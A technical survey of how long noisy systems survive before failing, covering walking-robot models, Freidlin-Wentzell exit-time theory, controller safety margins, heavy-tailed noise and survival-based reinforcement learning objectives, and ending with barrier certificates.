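Byl and Tedrake's simplest machine is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. It gains energy on the way down and loses some whenever a spoke hits the ground. On a constant slope of 8° it settles at a speed of 1.21 radians per second, measured when the supporting spoke is vertical, and would roll forever.

To model rough ground, they drew the slope for each step independently from a bell curve with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°, cut off at 10° either side of the mean. The wheel fails when it is too slow to get over the next spoke. Even with the cutoff, it can fail from any speed, because several uphill stretches in a row would stop it. They then divided the range of speeds into 250 values, added a failure state, and calculated the probability of moving from each speed to every other.

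The second-largest eigenvalue of this chain was 0.999998446, so the wheel has about a 1.55-in-a-million chance of failing at each step and a mean life of about 643,600 steps. Since the hazard is constant, half of such wheels would stop within about 446,000 steps, and 1.5% within 10,000. The mean life differs by less than 1% between the slowest and fastest starting speeds because the third eigenvalue is only 0.50009. Each impact leaves the wheel with half of its kinetic energy, so about half of any initial excess or shortage disappears at every step, and less than a thousandth is left after ten.

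Byl and Tedrake found that most wheels stop suddenly from speeds that are common in normal rolling, so a warning system that watched only for very low speeds would miss most failures. According to their equation for the wheel's speed, a wheel at exactly its steady speed stops in one step only if the next stretch of ground is almost level. A stretch that flat is more than five standard deviations from the mean and occurs about once in 15 million steps. Actual failures are over 20 times more common than that, so most must combine a wheel somewhat slower than average with an unusually flat stretch.

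The mean life falls steeply as the ground gets rougher. Byl and Tedrake had to plot it on a logarithmic scale, and on the smoothest ground it exceeded $10^{14}$ steps, where ordinary computer arithmetic can no longer distinguish $\lambda_2$ from 1. Their second machine shows the same pattern. This passive compass-gait walker has two stiff legs joined at the hip and no motor, and it walks down a gentle slope under its own weight. When the slope has a mean of 4° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, the walker takes about 180,000 steps on average before it falls. For a standard deviation of 1°, the paper gives 390 steps in one place and about 20 in another. Even with the higher figure, doubling the standard deviation cuts the mean life by a factor of more than 450.

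The build of the machine matters as much. A walker with its weight distributed differently between the hip and legs lasted only about 20 steps on the smoother ground, although an analysis without noise finds both walkers stable, able to walk forever on a perfectly even slope. The second walker has a narrower basin of attraction, the set of starting positions and speeds from which a walker on even ground recovers its normal gait, so ordinary disturbances bring it closer to the edge. Outside the basin either machine falls within about four steps, so the mean life of 180,000 steps applies only to a walker that starts inside it.

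This method needs a list of states fine enough to represent the machine, and the list grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine. The wheel needs one quantity, its speed, and the compass-gait walker needs three. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied the method to a simulated robot with a torso, hips and knees, which needs 12. Ten values for each quantity would make a trillion states. They avoided listing them all by starting from a single state, simulating a set of pushes, and adding a new state only when the robot ended up far enough from all the existing ones. The robot kept returning to a small part of the range of possible states, so one of their controllers needed 28,757 states and another only 857.

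Talele and Byl's controllers learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. In the test, the robot had a 60% chance of a hard push during each cycle of two steps. A controller trained without pushes lasted 32 steps on average, and one trained with them lasted 10,467.

Their results also show how much a computed lifetime depends on the list of disturbances. The second controller always recovered when moderate pushes came only from the front or only from behind, so its mean life was infinite in both cases, which Wu and colleagues' theorem allows when pushes are limited in size. When forward and backward pushes both occurred, some sequences knocked the robot over, and its mean life was 32,260 steps. In another test, with pushes in only 2% of cycles, the robot lasted about 958,000 cycles if no push came in the first tenth of a second of a cycle. It lasted only about 4,900 cycles when pushes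 could also come at that moment, so leaving them off the list would have overestimated its life by a factor of nearly 200.

For machines with too many states to list, Byl and Tedrake suggest estimating the mean life with reinforcement learning methods. If a robot receives one point for each step until it falls, its expected total score is its mean life in steps, and a learning program can estimate this from experience without a model of the robot. But the program needs data from falls or near-falls, which are rare if the robot is reliable.

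### The cheapest way out

Many systems move continuously, and for these there is a formula that doesn't require a list of states. Suppose that without noise the state would move with velocity $b(x)$ and come to rest at a stable point inside the safe set. Add noise of strength $\varepsilon$, equally strong in every direction:

$$dX = b(X)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a random push from a bell curve with variance $dt$. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, gives a short argument for why weak noise takes so long to push the state out. To move with velocity $v$ for a short time $\Delta t$, the state needs the noise to supply the difference, $(v-b)\Delta t$. The bell curve gives this a probability density proportional to $\exp(-|v-b|^2\Delta t/2\varepsilon)$. Pushes at different times are independent, so these factors multiply along a path, and the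 probability of following the whole path is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{S}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad S = \frac12\int |\dot X - b(X)|^2\,dt.$$

The quantity $S$, called the action, measures how much in total the noise must push against the system's natural motion to drive it along a given path. A path that follows the natural motion has zero action. Any path out of the safe set must go against that motion at some point, so its action is positive.

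The quasipotential $V(x)$ is the smallest action of any path from the resting point to $x$, however long the path takes. Let $\bar V$ be its lowest value on the boundary of the safe set, which is the least effort that can push the system out. In the late 1960s the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell proved that the mean exit time $M$ satisfies

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\varepsilon\ln M = \bar V, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad M \approx e^{\bar V/\varepsilon}.$$

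Only the least effort matters because the probabilities fall exponentially with $S/\varepsilon$. If $\bar V/\varepsilon$ is 50, a second way out with an action 10% higher is $e^5$, or about 150, times less likely than the easiest one. This ratio grows without limit as the noise gets weaker.

In one dimension the quasipotential has a simple picture, which Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, use to explain stability to ecologists. The state is a ball that rolls downhill on a surface of height $U(x)$, so that $b = -U'(x)$, while noise jostles it. Expanding the square in the action gives

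$$\frac12\int(\dot x + U')^2dt = \frac12\int(\dot x - U')^2dt + 2\int U'\dot x\,dt.$$

The last term is twice the height climbed, regardless of the route or the time taken. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when $\dot x = U'$, meaning the ball climbs exactly as it would roll down, but in reverse. The least effort is therefore twice the height of the lowest point on the rim.

Most systems with more than one dimension have no such surface, because their natural motion also circulates. The quasipotential still exists for them, but the easiest way out may not be the way back in reverse. In a standard two-dimensional example that Yan describes, the easiest route to the rim runs straight along an axis until the circulation passes a certain strength. A curved route then becomes easier, even though the resting points and the lowest point of the rim have not moved.

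Engineers often judge stability by how fast a system recovers from a small disturbance, but this can rank two stable states in the wrong order. If each state is pictured as a bowl, recovery speed depends on how steep the bowl is near the bottom, while the time noise takes to push the system out depends mainly on how deep it is. Nolting and Abbott model a lake that can be either clear, with little phosphorus, or murky, with a lot. The clear state recovers from small disturbances about 13% faster, but its bowl is 0.036 deep, compared with 0.047 for the murky state. At half the noise level they simulated, the standard formula gives a mean escape time of about 8,700 time units for the clear state and 84,000 for the murky one.

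The time to exit is nearly exponentially distributed for the same reason as in a Markov chain. The system takes a short, roughly fixed time to settle back near its resting point, but an exponentially long time to leave the safe set. Before it leaves, it drifts away from the resting point and returns a huge number of times, and each excursion is nearly independent of the one before. *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (Aleksian and Villeneuve, 2025) restates the full theorem, which also covers where the system exits. As the noise gets weaker, the probability of leaving anywhere except near the point or points of the boundary with the lowest quasipotential goes to zero. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the safe set is bounded, that it contains a single stable resting point, and that the motion without noise points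 inwards everywhere on the boundary.

### A margin in standard deviations

A simple controller that pulls a quantity back towards its target makes a good worked example. The quantity could be the temperature of a tank or a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. Its deviation $x$ from the target follows

$$dx = -kx\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $k$ is the strength of the correction and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. If there were no limits, $x$ would settle into a bell curve with standard deviation $s = \sigma/\sqrt{2k}$. The system fails when $x$ first reaches $a$ or $-a$.

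The mean exit time $m(x)$ from a starting point $x$ satisfies an equation like the one for the Markov chain. In a short time $dt$ the system uses up $dt$ of its expected life, so on average $m$ must fall by $dt$:

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 m'' - kx\,m' = -1, \qquad m(\pm a) = 0.$$

Solving for a start at the centre gives

$$m(0) = \frac{1}{k s^2}\int_0^a e^{x^2/2s^2}\int_0^x e^{-y^2/2s^2}\,dy\,dx.$$

If $a$ is several times $s$, the inner integral is close to $s\sqrt{\pi/2}$ for nearly all the values of $x$ that matter, and the outer one comes almost entirely from the region near $a$, where it contributes about $(s^2/a)\,e^{a^2/2s^2}$. The result is

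$$M \approx \frac1k\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{s}{a}\;e^{a^2/2s^2}.$$

*First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles* (Grebenkov, 2014) derives the same formula for a microscopic particle held in place by a spring-like force. The formula is about 5% too low when the limits are at $5s$ and less than 2% too low at $8s$. The exponent $a^2/2s^2$ is the quasipotential at the limit divided by the strength of the noise, in agreement with the general theory.

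In the table, $k$ is 1 per second, so the controller removes about 63% of a deviation in one second. The last two columns show what happens if the noise is 10% stronger than the engineer assumed and the limits are unchanged.

| Limits at | Mean life | Mean life with 10% more noise | Shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5s$ | 19 hours | 2.3 hours | 8 |
| $6s$ | 160 days | 8 days | 21 |
| $7s$ | 250 years | 4 years | 64 |
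| $8s$ | 390,000 years | 1,700 years | 235 |

Each extra standard deviation of margin multiplies the mean life by more than the one before. It also makes the computed life more sensitive to errors in $s$, because a given percentage error changes the exponent in proportion to the exponent's size. With a margin of $8s$, noise 1% stronger than assumed nearly halves the mean life.

A steady bias is similarly harmful. Grebenkov also gives a formula for a particle under a constant force, which corresponds to a controller whose true resting point is slightly off target. With limits at $8s$, an offset of $0.8s$, a tenth of the margin, shortens the mean life by a factor of about 200, to some 2,000 years. The offset brings one limit closer and moves the other further away, and practically all exits occur at the closer one.

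For the same reason, a wide margin on one side does little to make up for a narrow one on the other. With limits at $8s$ on one side and $9s$ on the other, about 4,400 exits happen at the nearer limit for every one at the farther limit. If both limits start at $8s$, moving one to $9s$ or removing it only doubles the mean life.

The starting point hardly affects the expected life. If the limits are at $8s$, a system that starts at $4s$ has an expected life only 17 minutes shorter than one that starts at the centre, because a system at the centre takes 17 minutes on average to reach $4s$. Starting at $7s$ shortens the expected life by about 250 years out of 390,000, because the pull towards the centre is so strong there that the system has less than one chance in a thousand of failing before it gets back.

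Strengthening the correction greatly lengthens the mean life in the model. If $k$ doubles and $\sigma$ stays the same, $s$ falls by 29%, so limits that were at $5s$ are now at about $7.1s$, and the mean life rises from 19 hours to about 200 years. A real controller would gain less, since a stronger response also amplifies measurement errors and may exceed what its motors can deliver.

### What the theory leaves open

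The Freidlin-Wentzell result gives the exponent but not the factor in front of the exponential. In the example with limits at $8s$, the exponential alone, in units of $1/k$, gives 2.5 million years, more than six times the correct answer. When the natural motion follows the slope of a surface, as for a ball in a cup, a formula gives the factor in terms of the surface's curvature at the bottom and at the point of exit. Aleksian and Villeneuve say that proving such a formula under Freidlin and Wentzell's general assumptions is an open problem. For a particular system, researchers can compute the factor numerically by studying small fluctuations around the easiest path. Yan notes that leaving out the factor is usually the main reason predictions disagree with experiments at moderate noise.

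The theorem also describes the limit as the noise goes to zero, without specifying how weak the noise has to be. If $\bar V/\varepsilon$ is 20 and the noise is weak enough for the exponent to be right to within 5%, the mean life lies between $e^{19}$ and $e^{21}$, and the upper figure is more than 7 times the lower. At any real level of noise, the system may even leave by a different route from the one the theory predicts. Yan compares a narrow channel that takes little action to pass through with a wide one that takes slightly more. The system is more likely to leave through the narrow channel when the noise is weak enough, but at higher noise the wide one can be more likely because many more paths go through it. In simulations of fluid flowing between two moving plates, the rare transitions between smooth flow and turbulence do not follow the path of least action.

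Aleksian and Villeneuve proved that the exponent tolerates small errors in the model, including errors that change over time. For any required accuracy in $\bar V$, a small enough bound on the model errors guarantees it. This is less reassuring in practice, because the mean life depends on $\bar V$ divided by $\varepsilon$, and dividing by a small number magnifies any remaining error. In the example, the 10% mistake about noise lowers the exponent from 32 to 26.4, which reduces the mean life by more than 99%.

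A more serious limitation is the assumption that noise consists of many small pushes. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, studied noise with occasional large jumps, where jumps of size $y$ occur at a rate proportional to $1/|y|^{1+\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Statisticians call such noise heavy-tailed because very large jumps are far more common than under a bell curve. When weak noise of this type pushes a system out of its safe region, it nearly always does so in a single jump.

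The mean life is then easy to work out. If $c$ is the amplitude of the noise and the limits are at $\pm a$, a jump from the centre crosses a limit only if its size before scaling by $c$ exceeds $a/c$. In Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's units, jumps that large arrive at a rate of $(2/\alpha)(c/a)^{\alpha}$, so the mean time until the first one is

$$M \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

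The mean life now grows only as a power of the margin, with no exponential factor. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich became interested in the problem because of climate records from Greenland ice, in which an earlier analysis had found noise with $\alpha$ of about 1.75. With that value, widening the limits by 60% makes the mean life 2.3 times longer. In the bell-curve example, the same change, from $5s$ to $8s$, makes it about 180 million times longer.

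The new formula does not include the strength of the correction. A controller that pulls the state back harder does little against a jump that carries it over the limit at once, so the mean life depends on the distance to the limit rather than the height of the barrier. But the formula is less sensitive to mistakes, since noise 10% stronger than assumed shortens the mean life by only about 15%. *Lévy noise* is the general name for noise with jumps. *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) covers the cases in between, where large jumps occur but are rarer than under a power law. In these cases, the exit time depends on both the type of noise and the shape of the surface.

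Engineers can't easily tell from ordinary operation which kind of noise they have. In the example with $k$ equal to 1 per second, about an hour and a half of recording is enough to estimate $s$ to within roughly 1%. But the deviation reaches $5s$ only about once in 19 hours, so the recording would probably contain nothing that large and would give no direct evidence of how often shocks of $8s$ occur. The distribution of failure times doesn't distinguish the two kinds either, because the exit time is close to exponential with both.

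The noise Imkeller and Pavlyukevich studied could include a bell-curve part as well as jumps, but when the noise was weak, the bell-curve part did not affect the leading estimate of the mean life. The usual disturbances also matter little in the worked example if rare shocks are added. Suppose a shock big enough to push the system across its limits arrives once a century on average, perhaps from a cause the noise model leaves out. The two hazards add, so a system with a calculated mean life of 390,000 years has an actual mean life of about 100 years. Doubling the strength of the correction would make the calculated mean life astronomically longer but barely change the actual one.

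## Controllers designed to survive as long as possible

An engineer who can compute the mean exit time for one controller can also search for the controller that makes it longest. That controller may be a bad choice for a short mission, because maximizing the mean exit time doesn't necessarily maximize the probability of surviving until a given time.

### Three objectives

Suppose a system moves between a finite number of safe states, and the controller chooses an action $a$ at each step. Let $p_{ij}(a)$ be the probability that this action takes the system from safe state $i$ to safe state $j$. The remaining probability is the chance that the system fails at that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and engineers look for the best one with a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may come next.

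To maximise the mean time to failure, let the controller earn one point for every step until it fails. The best expected total $M(i)$ from state $i$ satisfies

$$M(i) = \max_a\Big[1 + \sum_j p_{ij}(a)\,M(j)\Big].$$

This equation adds a choice of action to the earlier equation for expected life. The best action depends only on the state, not on how long the system has been running.

For a mission of fixed length, let $S_n(i)$ be the best achievable probability of surviving $n$ more steps. Then $S_0(i) = 1$, and

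$$S_n(i) = \max_a \sum_j p_{ij}(a)\,S_{n-1}(j).$$

The best action in a given state may now depend on $n$, so the controller must know the time as well as the state.

The remaining objective concerns the long run, when the probability of survival shrinks by a nearly constant factor $\lambda$ at each step. To make that decay as slow as possible, the controller solves

$$\lambda\,v(i) = \max_a \sum_j p_{ij}(a)\,v(j), \qquad v(i) > 0,$$

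for the largest $\lambda$. The number $v(i)$ measures how good a starting point state $i$ is for a very long run, compared with the other states. For a fixed policy, $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of a metastable chain, and $1-\lambda$ is its settled hazard per step. The equation works most simply when the system can get from any safe state to any other.

Learning programs seldom use any of these equations as they stand. They usually maximise a discounted total, in which a point earned $t$ steps from now counts as only $\gamma^t$ of a point, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The discount keeps the total finite. It also changes the objective, in a way that is easy to work out for survival points. Let $N$ be a random number of steps, independent of the system, with $P(N=t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which statisticians call a geometric distribution. If $T$ is the exit time, then

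$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(T>t) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}P(N=t)\,P(T>t) = P(T>N).$$

A controller that maximises discounted survival points is maximising its chance of outliving a mission of random length, which ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The average length is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 steps for a discount factor of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. Choosing a discount factor therefore sets the horizon, even if the choice is made for numerical convenience. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this interpretation of discounting.

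### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A has a constant hazard of 0.001 per hour. Policy B fails immediately 5% of the time and otherwise has a hazard of 0.0005 per hour. The last two rows of the table use hourly steps.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to failure | 1,000 hours | 1,900 hours | B |
| Chance of surviving 10 hours | 99.0% | 94.5% | A |
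| Chance of surviving 1,000 hours | 37% | 58% | B |
| Long-run hazard per hour | 0.001 | 0.0005 | B |
| Discounted survival, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 91.0% | 90.5% | A |
| Discounted survival, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 50% | 63% | B |

For missions of fixed length, A is better up to about 103 hours and B is better after that. Under the discounted objective, the better machine changes at a discount factor of about 0.991, so factors of 0.99 and 0.999 lead to different choices.

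The mean life and the long-run hazard can also rank the two controllers differently. If B failed immediately 60% of the time, its mean life would be 800 hours, shorter than A's. B would still have the lower long-run hazard, because the long-run hazard is unaffected by any one-time loss at the start.

Suppose a machine begins with policy A and can switch to B at any time. The switch could be a restart that has a 5% chance of destroying the machine and otherwise halves its hazard. To maximise the chance of finishing a mission, the machine should switch immediately if more than 103 hours remain and otherwise never. A machine that maximises its mean life will always switch. Even with ten hours left, it would take a 5% risk of immediate failure to reduce a 1% risk of failing during the mission, because its objective doesn't account for when the mission ends.

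Such conflicts arise only when an action raises the risk of failure now and lowers it later. If the effects of every action fade within a few steps, failures are rare, and the mission is much longer than those few steps, then doing well on any of the objectives requires keeping the settled hazard low, so nearly the same policy is best for all of them.

### How much survival a controller can buy

Even the best controller may face a ceiling. Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control*, worked out when there is one for linear systems with weak noise. "Residence time" is their name for the exit time. The system follows

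$$dx = (Ax + Bu)\,dt + \varepsilon\,C\,dw,$$

where $x$ lists the quantities that describe it, $u$ is the control and $w$ is the noise. The columns of the matrix $B$ are the directions in which the controller can push, and the columns of $C$ are the directions in which the noise pushes. With a control proportional to the state, the mean exit time grows like $e^{\mu/\varepsilon^2}$, so the question is how large the controller can make $\mu$.

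If the controller can stabilise the system and can push in every direction in which the noise pushes, $\mu$ has no upper limit, and the designer can make the residence time as long as they like. The lane-keeping or temperature controller with correction strength $k$ is an example. Noise and correction act on the same quantity, and the exponent is $ka^2/\sigma^2$, so doubling $k$ doubles the exponent. If the noise pushes in some direction that the controller can't, the residence time has an upper limit.

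A small example shows where the ceiling comes from. Random pushes move a vehicle sideways, while the controller can change only its sideways speed:

$$dx_1 = x_2\,dt + \varepsilon\,dw, \qquad dx_2 = u\,dt.$$

The position $x_1$ must stay within $\pm a$ and the speed $x_2$ within $\pm b$. For every stabilising linear controller, the product of the variances of position and speed, each in units of $\varepsilon^2$, is greater than 1/4. A controller that reacts more sharply to position errors can hold the position steadier only by making the speed more erratic. Well-chosen gains can bring the exponent close to $ab/\varepsilon^2$, but no gains can raise it above that limit. If the vehicle's sideways speed is unrestricted, $b$ is infinite and the limit disappears.

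Whether a controller can postpone failure for as long as desired depends on what counts as failure. *Output Aiming Control* (Meerkov and Runolfsson, 1987) gives the example of a missile that random torques cause to roll. The controller commands the actuators that move the ailerons, so it does not act directly where the noise does, and it cannot keep the whole state within arbitrary limits for arbitrarily long. But the mission only requires the roll angle to stay within limits, and the controller can achieve any residence time for that angle alone.

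In their other example, even the logarithm of the mean exit time has a ceiling. A motor at the hub of a flexible robot arm must hold the tip in place while random torques disturb it. Because the arm bends, turning the hub initially moves the tip the wrong way, and no controller can respond immediately. If the tip must stay within $\pm a$, the logarithm of the mean exit time can't exceed about $10.87\,a^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the model's units, so halving $a$ divides this maximum by four.

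For a single output with symmetric limits, the exponent is $a^2$ divided by twice the output's variance, so the controller that survives longest is the one that minimises this variance. Meerkov and Runolfsson point out that a well-known worst-case design, which minimises the largest amplification of a disturbance at any single frequency, leads to equal amplification at every frequency for a system with a ceiling. White noise contains all frequencies, so the output's variance then grows without limit and the exponent falls to zero.

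All this assumes perfect measurement. *Theory of residence time control by output feedback* (Meerkov and Runolfsson, 1991) showed that noisy measurements always limit the exponent. In the simplest case, noise of strength $\sigma$ moves a single quantity and the sensor adds noise of strength $\nu$. The best possible estimate then has an error variance of $\sigma\nu$. No controller can hold the quantity steadier than it can measure it, so the exponent is at most $a^2/2\sigma\nu$, however strong the motor.

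Limits on the motor matter as well. The result that any residence time is achievable relies on gains that can grow without bound, and a real actuator has a maximum push. Suppose that $dx = u\,dt + \sigma\,dW$ and that $u$ can't exceed $U$ in either direction. The policy with the longest mean life always pushes towards the centre at full strength, and from the centre it lasts

$$M = \frac{\sigma^2}{2U^2}\left(e^{2Ua/\sigma^2} - 1\right) - \frac{a}{U}.$$

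The exponent is now $2Ua/\sigma^2$, which is finite. The earlier controller with limits at $8s$ had a mean life of 390,000 years, but it needed to push at $8s$ per second close to the limits. With a motor that can manage only $4s$ per second, its mean life would be about 260 years. Pushing at full strength all the time would raise this to about 156,000 years, the longest possible with that motor. With a motor half as strong, limited to $2s$ per second, the longest possible mean life is 26 days.

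### A walker that plans for rough ground

Byl and Tedrake used the equation for mean life to design a controller for a two-legged compass-gait walker, which they gave a motor at the hip and a push-off from the toe at every step. Once per step, the policy chooses a target angle between the legs from 11 values between 15° and 40°, and a simpler controller drives the legs towards it. The height of each new foothold is random. Their model had 19,000 combinations of leg positions and speeds, so they could solve the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. They started with a guess for the value of each state and improved it until the policy stopped changing.

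When successive footholds differed in height with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a walker whose controller had only these statistics lasted 76 steps on average. One whose controller also had the height of the next foothold lasted 12,000 steps. It could take a shorter step uphill, which wastes less energy, or a longer one downhill. At 0.5 cm, the first walker lasted about 10,000 steps and the second more than a billion. A walker with the same build but no motor, which needs a downhill slope to walk, lasted 9.3 steps.

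These figures don't separate the benefit of planning for noise from the benefit of having a motor, since Byl and Tedrake give no lifetime for a motorised walker designed for smooth ground. In another test that bears on this question, they simulated a 7-metre stretch of ground that repeated forever and exaggerated its bumps until a controller with information about the whole stretch could only just keep walking. A controller with information about only one step ahead also kept walking, provided that it used values computed for random ground to rate the state each step would leave the walker in. Without those values, it could predict only whether the next step would succeed, and it walked badly. The model of the noise supplied the information needed to choose steps that left the walker in a good state for later ground, which is harder than choosing steps that succeed.

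Looking one step ahead was enough because the walker's starting state soon stops affecting its motion. Byl (2008), in *Metastable Legged-Robot Locomotion*, says this takes one to three steps, though she warns that some terrain has dead ends or cliffs that require longer plans. Byl and Tedrake used a discount factor of 0.9, so their controller maximised the chance of still walking after a random number of steps that averages ten. On that measure, a walker with a mean life of 12,000 steps scores 99.92% and one with a mean life of a billion steps scores 99.999999%. The policy should still be close to the one with the longest mean life, because the effects of a bad step show up within ten steps. A horizon of ten steps would miss a danger that built up over thousands, as overheating might.

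When the walker's state fell between two states in Byl's list, her program averaged the steps recommended for them. This caused a problem near gaps, where a short step and a long step could both be safe but their average put the foot in the gap. She solved it by simulating each candidate step, discarding the ones that failed, and choosing among the rest by the value of the state each led to.

### Survival as a reward

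Byl and Tedrake had a model of their machine. A reinforcement learning program can improve its policy by trial and error without one, but its designer has to decide what to reward. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) proposes rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next one. The probability of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its logarithm is the sum of these rewards, and standard learning programs maximise a sum of rewards.

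Yoshida's objective is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the true survival probability, because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The two can rank policies differently. Suppose one route always gives a 50% chance of survival, while another gives 90% in good weather and 1% in bad, and the weather is good 60% of the time. The second route is safer, with a 54% chance of survival. But the logarithm penalises near-certain death so heavily that the second route's average logarithm is the same as that of a route with a constant 15% chance of survival, so Yoshida's objective favours the first route. When survival is close to certain on every path, the logarithm is nearly equal to minus the hazard, and the gap between the bound and the true value becomes negligible.

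Yoshida tested a simulated robot on a 3-by-3 grid, where it had to keep its battery near 60% by finding food. The grid also contained a poisonous object that halved the robot's chance of surviving the next step. The robot received no reward for eating, but it learned to regulate its battery, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. A robot that moved at random lasted no more than about 25 steps.

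In intensive care, the period that matters ends when the patient leaves. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, defines $Q(s,a)$ as the probability that a patient in state $s$ survives the stay if doctors give treatment $a$ now and the best treatments afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \big(1-h(s,a)\big)\,E\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $h$ is the hazard over the next hour and $s'$ is the patient's next state. The value is 1 on release and 0 at death. The chance of surviving the hour takes the place of the discount factor, so nobody has to choose a horizon. Nanayakkara's proof that the method converges assumes that the hazard always exceeds some positive number until release.

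Nanayakkara applied the method to the records of 18,472 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gave clearly lower values to patients who died than to survivors. A standard method that rewarded release and penalised death did worse. Its median value for patients who died was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, even in their last 24 hours. The new values are therefore better warnings of death, but Nanayakkara doesn't claim that the recommended treatments would save anyone, since we can't tell from old records what would have happened under different treatment.

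Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated human bodies to walk. They define "survival" by limits on the body's speed, the force on its feet, the strain on its joints and the number of muscles in use, rather than by whether it stays upright. At each step the program adds up how far the body exceeds these limits and treats the run as continuing with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the total excess and $\lambda$ here is a fixed penalty strength. The simulation itself does not stop, but any excess makes later rewards count for less. The reward at each step is 1 minus a measure of muscular effort.

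For a body with 22 muscles, survival was 0.691 with the full reward and 0.683 with a reward for survival alone, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The policy trained for survival alone also used more effort and exceeded the limits by more. One explanation is that the full reward already rewards survival, because a body that walks with little effort receives nearly a full point for each step it continues, so optimising for survival directly adds little. The comparison covers one body and three training runs per version, so it does not show that 0.69 is the best achievable. The horizon is also short. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a fortieth of a second, 0.69 is the chance of continuing for a random period that averages about 2.5 seconds.

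Most machines have a job besides surviving, so a designer may prefer to cap the probability of failure and minimise cost within that cap. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cap with a penalty $\eta$ for leaving the safe set before the mission ends. The method finds the policy with the lowest total cost, including the penalty, then adjusts $\eta$ until the probability of failure meets the cap. Many earlier methods added up the probabilities of being unsafe at separate moments, which overstates the probability of failure and makes the controller too cautious. This method avoids the overestimate by applying the penalty once, at the exit time.

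For example, a robot may have a short route that costs 1 and fails 5% of the time, and a long route that costs 3 and fails 1% of the time. The short route has the lower total cost as long as the charge for failure, $\eta$, is below 50. If the cap is 2%, the charge has to rise past 50 so that the robot takes the long route. If the cap is 3%, no charge makes either route fail exactly that often, and the robot would have to toss a coin between them. Patil and colleagues prove that this kind of gap does not arise in their continuous problem, under an assumption about the dynamics and the costs.

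A penalty for failure can also cause problems if it is too low. In their formulation, operating penalties stop accumulating when the system fails, so a robot facing a long mission with high operating penalties might minimize its total by crashing early. Milosevic and colleagues' reward instead encourages the system to keep running, since every additional step can only add to the total reward.

### Why rare failures teach so little

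A learning program improves by comparing outcomes, but a reliable system rarely fails, so it provides few failures to compare. Suppose one policy fails on average twice per million steps and another fails once. After ten million steps each, they would be expected to fail 20 and 10 times. The difference is less than two standard deviations, so the worse policy could look as good as the better one by chance. A program that tries thousands of small changes to its policy can't practically run 20 million steps for each comparison.

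Discounting makes the difference even harder to see. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy with a mean life of a million steps has a 99.990% chance of outliving the random mission, and one with a mean life of ten million has a 99.999% chance. A tenfold improvement in reliability changes the score by about 0.00009. Milosevic and colleagues' program learned an estimate of survival of 0.598 when the measured value was 0.691, an error about a thousand times larger than the difference the program would need to detect.

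A longer horizon increases the difference in score but not the number of failures. A single lifetime is also a very noisy measure, because its standard deviation equals its mean when the hazard is constant. Estimating the mean lifetime to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and these take longer to collect as the policy improves. Memory is another constraint. Milosevic and colleagues' program stored a million steps of experience for training. If a policy fails once in ten million steps, a store of that size contains no failures about 90% of the time.

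One remedy is to train the program on a larger share of failures than the data contain. Deaths made up only 0.07% of the hourly records in Nanayakkara's data, so the program that estimated the hazard oversampled patients who died, and half the time it used their final hour. A program trained this way may overestimate the hazard unless someone corrects for the sampling. Over the average stay of about 141 hours, an hourly hazard that was too high by 0.001 would make the computed probability of survival about 13% too low.

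Another remedy is to reward the program for avoiding near misses, as Milosevic and colleagues do with their limits on speed and force. Near misses occur far more often than falls, so the program gets information at almost every step. But they have to resemble the failures. Low speeds, for example, would be a poor warning for Byl and Tedrake's rolling wheel, and if the noise has large jumps, failures may come without warning.

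## Turning a target failure rate into a controller certificate

A learning program needs failures to learn from, but an engineer with a mathematical model of a system and its noise can prove a limit on the failure rate without observing any. The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function $V$ that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set. In the simplest case, the engineer shows that from every safe state the expected score after one step is no higher than the present score:

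$$E[V(x_{n+1}) \mid x_n] \le V(x_n).$$

Now imagine freezing the score at the moment of failure. Its expected value can then never rise above the starting score $V(x_0)$. Every run that has failed contributes at least 1 to that expected value and no run contributes less than 0, so the probability of failure can't exceed it either:

$$P(\text{the system ever leaves the safe set}) \le V(x_0).$$

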